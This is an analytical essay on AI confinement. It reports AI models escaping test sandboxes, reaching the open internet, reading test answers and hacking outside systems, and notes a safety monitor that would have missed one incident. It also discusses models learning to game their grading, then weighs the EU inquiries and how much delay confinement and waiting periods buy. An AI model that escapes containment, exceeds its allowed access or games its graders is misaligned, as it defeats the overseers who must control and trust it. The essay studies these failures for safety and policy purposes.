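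Outsiders disclosed the case involving Moonshot, a Chinese company. The research firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment that the UK institute had developed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. The model reached the open internet and read the test's answers, but it didn't hack anyone, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so Moonshot couldn't confine every copy.

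### Correctable mistakes

Most of these incidents look like mistakes in setting up tests. Irregular told reporters that the Meta case did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", and Huo called it "basically human error". All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore attributes the problem to how companies buy and check their tests rather than to four separate models.

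On this reading, the incidents are weak evidence about how well sound confinement works, because the models weren't soundly confined. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. None of these models talked a gatekeeper into releasing it or escaped from a computer that had no connection to anything else.

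The reading fits OpenAI's case less well. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the models escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that widely used isolation software probably contained many undiscovered flaws. OpenAI could have avoided this escape by removing the service that connected the sandbox to the internet, but the models would then have lacked software they needed for their work. The escape was therefore still partly the result of a choice to make the sandbox more useful.

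### Mistakes as the normal condition

The other reading is that large organisations make such mistakes all the time, so anyone relying on confinement has to expect them. One company's faulty set-up exposed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

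| Incident | First known access or start of test | Discovery | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 26 May | 19 July | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 7 months |
| UK institute, internet deliberately on | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

The eight-week delay at OpenAI is in some ways the most troubling, because one team had seen part of the problem near the beginning, but the people who decided to restart the tests didn't have that information or didn't understand it. Better software might not have helped.

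There is also evidence of routine faults from before the summer. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than they could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as broken tasks and misconfigurations. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes another lab test, about seven months before July, in which a company forgot to switch on its guardrails and its agent broke into a system and stole credentials.

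Rare mistakes are hard to avoid when an AI is run many times. The first three Anthropic incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That is lower than the 1 in 10,000 that Turchin used to illustrate acceptable risk. At Anthropic's rate, a project that ran its AI 1,000 times would have about a 4 per cent chance of an incident, but one that ran it 141,006 times would almost certainly have at least one. A confinement project could lower its risk by using its AI sparingly, which companies that train and test models can't easily do.

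These models were also far from superintelligent. Anthropic's models used basic techniques against poorly protected systems, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its own soon. A more capable AI would need a smaller mistake and less time to escape, and it might also hide what it had done. Anthropic found its incidents by reading transcripts, and it says Claude never tried to hide its actions in them. The same search might have found less if a model had tried. Researchers are working on ways to supervise models they don't trust, but one of Anthropic's existing monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

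The first reading is right that sound confinement remains possible and the known faults can be fixed. The second matters more to anyone who hopes to gain time, because only the confinement that a developer actually builds can delay an intelligence explosion. A small, well-funded project that kept one machine off every network might do much better than these companies. It would have to resist connecting the machine to anything useful, and it would need layers of protection that fail independently, whereas Anthropic's outside tests had depended largely on one layer.

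The incidents offer some support for Yampolskiy's advice to confine weaker AIs first and improve the methods as the AIs improve. The companies learned about serious faults while the damage was still limited, and they changed their practices within weeks. But they learned late and partly by luck, and there has been little time to see whether the changes work. In September, MLex (2026) reported another hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, this one aimed at a German website.

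### The European Commission's inquiries

By 31 July the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had decided the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

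Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission wants to know more about the breaches, including whether they affected organisations based in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

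Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development on models that a company hasn't placed on the market or put into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. The companies intended their tests to take place in closed environments, but the models acted on real systems, so each side can find support in the text.

The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption covered models that escape from tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, argues that the Act already applies, because it can't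 be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that gets out. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even if they happened during internal research.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, doubts that the Act is strong enough even where it applies. He told MLex that the AI Office could only impose fines and couldn't keep a model off the European market. This seems to understate its powers, since the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But Scannell is right that such an order might achieve little if the model was still available on the internet.

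OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so it would be among the easiest models to exempt under a broad reading of the exemption, even though it was more capable than the models OpenAI was selling. Under that reading, the Act would not require companies to confine their strongest models well if they kept them unreleased.

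## How much time confinement can gain

Confining a dangerous AI can delay harm only until the AI escapes, its developer releases it, or someone else builds a comparable AI and leaves it unconfined, whichever comes first.

Suppose the confinement would hold for 24 months, the developer has a lead of 4 months, and its owners would wait 9 months before releasing the AI. The delay is then at most 4 months, the length of the lead. It would still be at most 4 months if engineers improved the confinement to hold for 48 months. Slowing the AI's clock, as Chalmers suggested for failed simulated worlds, wouldn't increase the delay either, because it would only help the confinement hold for longer.

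Nobody would know these periods in advance, and the uncertainty shortens the delay that people should expect. Suppose that 24, 4 and 9 months are only averages, and that each period is equally likely to end in the next month however long it has already lasted. The rates at which they end then add up to 1/24 + 1/4 + 1/9, or about 0.40 a month, so the average delay is 1/0.40, or about 2.5 months. Doubling the developer's lead would help far more than doubling the strength of the box:

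| Change | Average delay |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 months |
| Confinement holds twice as long | 2.6 months |
| Owners wait twice as long | 2.9 months |
| Lead lasts twice as long | 3.6 months |

These figures treat the three periods as independent, which is too simple. Owners who see a rival catching up will probably become less willing to wait.

### How far ahead the leading developers are

A lead of 4 months is fairly realistic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Published scores fit this estimate. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the research group Epoch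 AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On cybersecurity, the best open-weight model did about as well as the best closed models had done 6 or 7 months earlier.

The time confinement can gain is limited by the confining developers' lead over the first developer who doesn't confine a comparable AI. If every leading American company confined its strongest models, this limit would rise from a few months to 6 to 12 months, which is their lead over Chinese developers. It could hardly rise further while anyone was publishing open-weight models, because nobody can confine those.

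A project that put most of its effort into confining its AI, and little into preventing theft, might lose its 4-month lead in an afternoon. Anyone who copied the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run the same AI without confining it.

### A confined AI that does AI research

The calculation so far is for a confined AI that stays the same throughout the delay. Its owners would probably want it to do AI research, and confinement needn't prevent that. The AI could read the code and experimental results that people brought it, and write new code for them to run. By running that code, the owners would supply the extra hardware that confinement was supposed to deny the AI.

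If the AI doubled the pace of research, the 4 months would bring 8 months of progress. If its improvements also sped up later research, so that the pace rose steadily from two to four times the old one, the same 4 months would bring 12 months of progress. The box would also have to hold the AI's successors, and a box that could have held the original for 24 months might hold them for much less time. The extra speed comes from how people use the AI, and an unconfined AI might speed up research even more. But owners who use a confined AI for this research speed up the intelligence explosion while delaying its effects.

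This research would also lengthen the developer's lead if its rivals kept to the old pace. After 4 months, the developer would have made 8 months of progress and the rivals 4, so a 4-month lead would have grown to 8 months. That makes the research tempting even for a cautious developer. But the rivals would still reach the original AI's level after 4 months, and they could then release an AI of that level.

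### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

In 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, about the speed in the example (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, so the 4 months in the example might bring anything from about 5 to 12 months of progress at the earlier rate.

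METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

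METR saw stronger evidence than this, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. The redaction is a sensible way to protect a lead, which any delay depends on, but it leaves outsiders to take METR's main conclusion largely on trust.

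Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

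Doubling the pace of overall AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

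Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day outside. This is far less than the million to one in Vinge's story, but here people speed up along with the AI. She thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

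By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some parts of the research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI was by then writing most of Google's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, but the new model scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

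The companies may differ in how much their researchers gain from AI. Google might also have found a larger gain if outsiders had spent eleven weeks looking. Its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Even if Google had no speed-up before October, it had kept close to the leaders, since Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, as Mantell and Stewart report. Acceleration at Anthropic had therefore not yet produced a long lead, at least among released models.

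### Putting the same labour into alignment

A developer could use the confined AI for alignment research instead. On Cotra's assumptions, ten times the labour with the same computing power for experiments would make research about √10, or 3.2, times as fast. If alignment research works the same way, 4 months would bring nearly 13 months of progress on alignment without the confined AI becoming more capable. With ten times the computing power as well, the 4 months would bring 40 months of progress.

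This is the best case for confinement as a way to gain time, because it makes a short delay worth much more than its length suggests. It depends on how the developer divides its labour and computing power between capabilities and safety. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is transferring more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment and other projects. The division of computing power is harder to establish. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check it, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

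Even a generous division may not help, because people would still have to judge alignment research from an AI they don't trust. A team that received 13 months of research in 4 months would also have only 4 months to read it. The developer might do better to have the AI build things that people can check, such as verified software for the box, but this would lengthen a period already longer than the lead.

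In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that people are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI accelerates the research. If he is right that many years of slowdown are necessary, a company with a lead of a few months can't provide them alone, however well it uses its AI.

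### Anthropic's pause and its waiting period

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026, that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In November he announced in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

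Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close together the companies are. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the model is roughly right, Anthropic also loses very little of its lead. The pause may still have been worthwhile, because six more weeks of security work make an AI harder to steal, even if it arrives only three days later.

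The other measure is closer to confinement. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company describes this as an experiment. Amodei also proposed that the law should require such a wait, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During the wait a new AI can't help to build its successor, so the measure slows the explosion itself, which a box around an AI that is busy with research doesn't do. The AI Futures Project estimated what each wait would achieve if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress:

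| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The gains are modest partly because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits. Even so, the 14-day wait gains several times as much time as the six-week pause.

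The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. At 14 days each, six more generations of Claude would add up to 84 days of waiting, and the actual delay would presumably be shorter.

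Amodei rejects stopping AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes that people can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Both treat the lead over China as the limit on what the United States can do alone. They disagree mainly about whether that lead would give enough time.

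### The pressure to release

A developer with a long lead and a secure way to confine its AI could still decide to release it. In their 2015 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that oracles, AIs confined to answering questions, are unlikely to stay that way for long. Trading programs already buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade, and a firm that insisted on approval would lose to firms that didn't. Armies have a similar reason to let weapons act without waiting for an operator. Even where people formally have the final say, they may lack the time or confidence to question the machine's advice.

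The pressure to end confinement early could come from people who need cures, not only from greed. In the September essay, Amodei explains why he feels the benefits of AI are urgent by mentioning that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a confined AI designed a promising cancer drug, patients and their families would want to know why it wasn't working on every other cancer too. The better the AI's answers were, the harder it would be to defend the other 8 months of a 9-month wait.

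Some staff at the leading companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have had difficulty containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

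OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The point about internal models seems right, because the models in the summer's incidents did their damage during tests, and some of them were not available to the public.

Keeping a model internal is also a poor way to get the benefits of confinement. Customers and patients would go without the AI, while the company could still use it for the work most likely to speed up an explosion. Outsiders would find it harder to see how fast AI was advancing. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but the results for internal models rule this out.

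### Three years or much longer

The value of a delay of a few months depends on how soon the danger would otherwise arrive. Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If a takeover is three years away, 4 months would be about a ninth of the time left, and well worth having. But Christiano's worry also weakens the case for handing alignment research to a confined AI, because an AI that had learned to game its grading might produce research that merely impressed its graders.

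Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it isn't evidence against their view. Epoch's trial of six models on 11 tasks from its own work gives their view some support, since Mantell and Stewart's summary of whether AI could do the group's jobs is "not yet".

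If institutions do set the pace, people will have more time to respond to AI than a benchmark suggests, and confinement will matter less. They would need better institutions and a society that can absorb shocks, which Kapoor and colleagues call the most neglected defence. Four months would contribute little to that, because a tenfold gain in research labour doesn't make a parliament work ten times as fast.

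Kapoor and colleagues' argument is most convincing about effects that depend on people adopting AI, such as changes in employment or medicine, since a hospital can take years to buy new software. An AI trying to take over wouldn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it, just as the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need the company to be a customer. Christiano could therefore be right about the danger even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the economy.

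### What an international agreement would add

In the example, an agreement requiring every capable developer to confine its AI would remove the 4-month limit, leaving the 9 months that owners would wait before releasing their AIs. If the agreement also prevented release, the limit would be the 24 months that the box would hold, and a stronger box would gain time only in that case.

An agreement would also increase the number of confined AIs. If six developers each had one, and each AI's confinement lasted 24 months on average and failed independently, the first failure would come after an average of 24/6, or 4, months and end the delay. An agreement would therefore gain more time if it also limited the number of such AIs, which is close to Good's 1962 proposal for a single machine under the United Nations.

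Britain has proposed a looser agreement. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). These aims don't include a speed limit or a duty to confine dangerous models, so the compact alone wouldn't lengthen any delay. Disclosure could help developers fix faults in their boxes sooner, after a summer in which some failures went unnoticed for months.

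The independent checks might matter more. A developer will hold back only if it believes its rivals are holding back too, and nobody can tell from outside whether a rival's strongest model is confined or designing its successor. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about this in eleven weeks if a company lets them in. But Anthropic could redact whatever it liked and withdraw the check on its computing power, so an agreement would have to settle such terms in advance. Governments would find it even harder to open their companies to inspectors from a rival country. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes a hotline the two countries have set up for reporting incidents.

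To extend the delay, an agreement would also have to be in force, with inspectors already at work, before a company's lead ran out. Agreements on dangerous technologies have often taken longer to negotiate than the year that Britain's presidency lasts. If the lead were 4 months, governments would have to start negotiating before the company built its AI.
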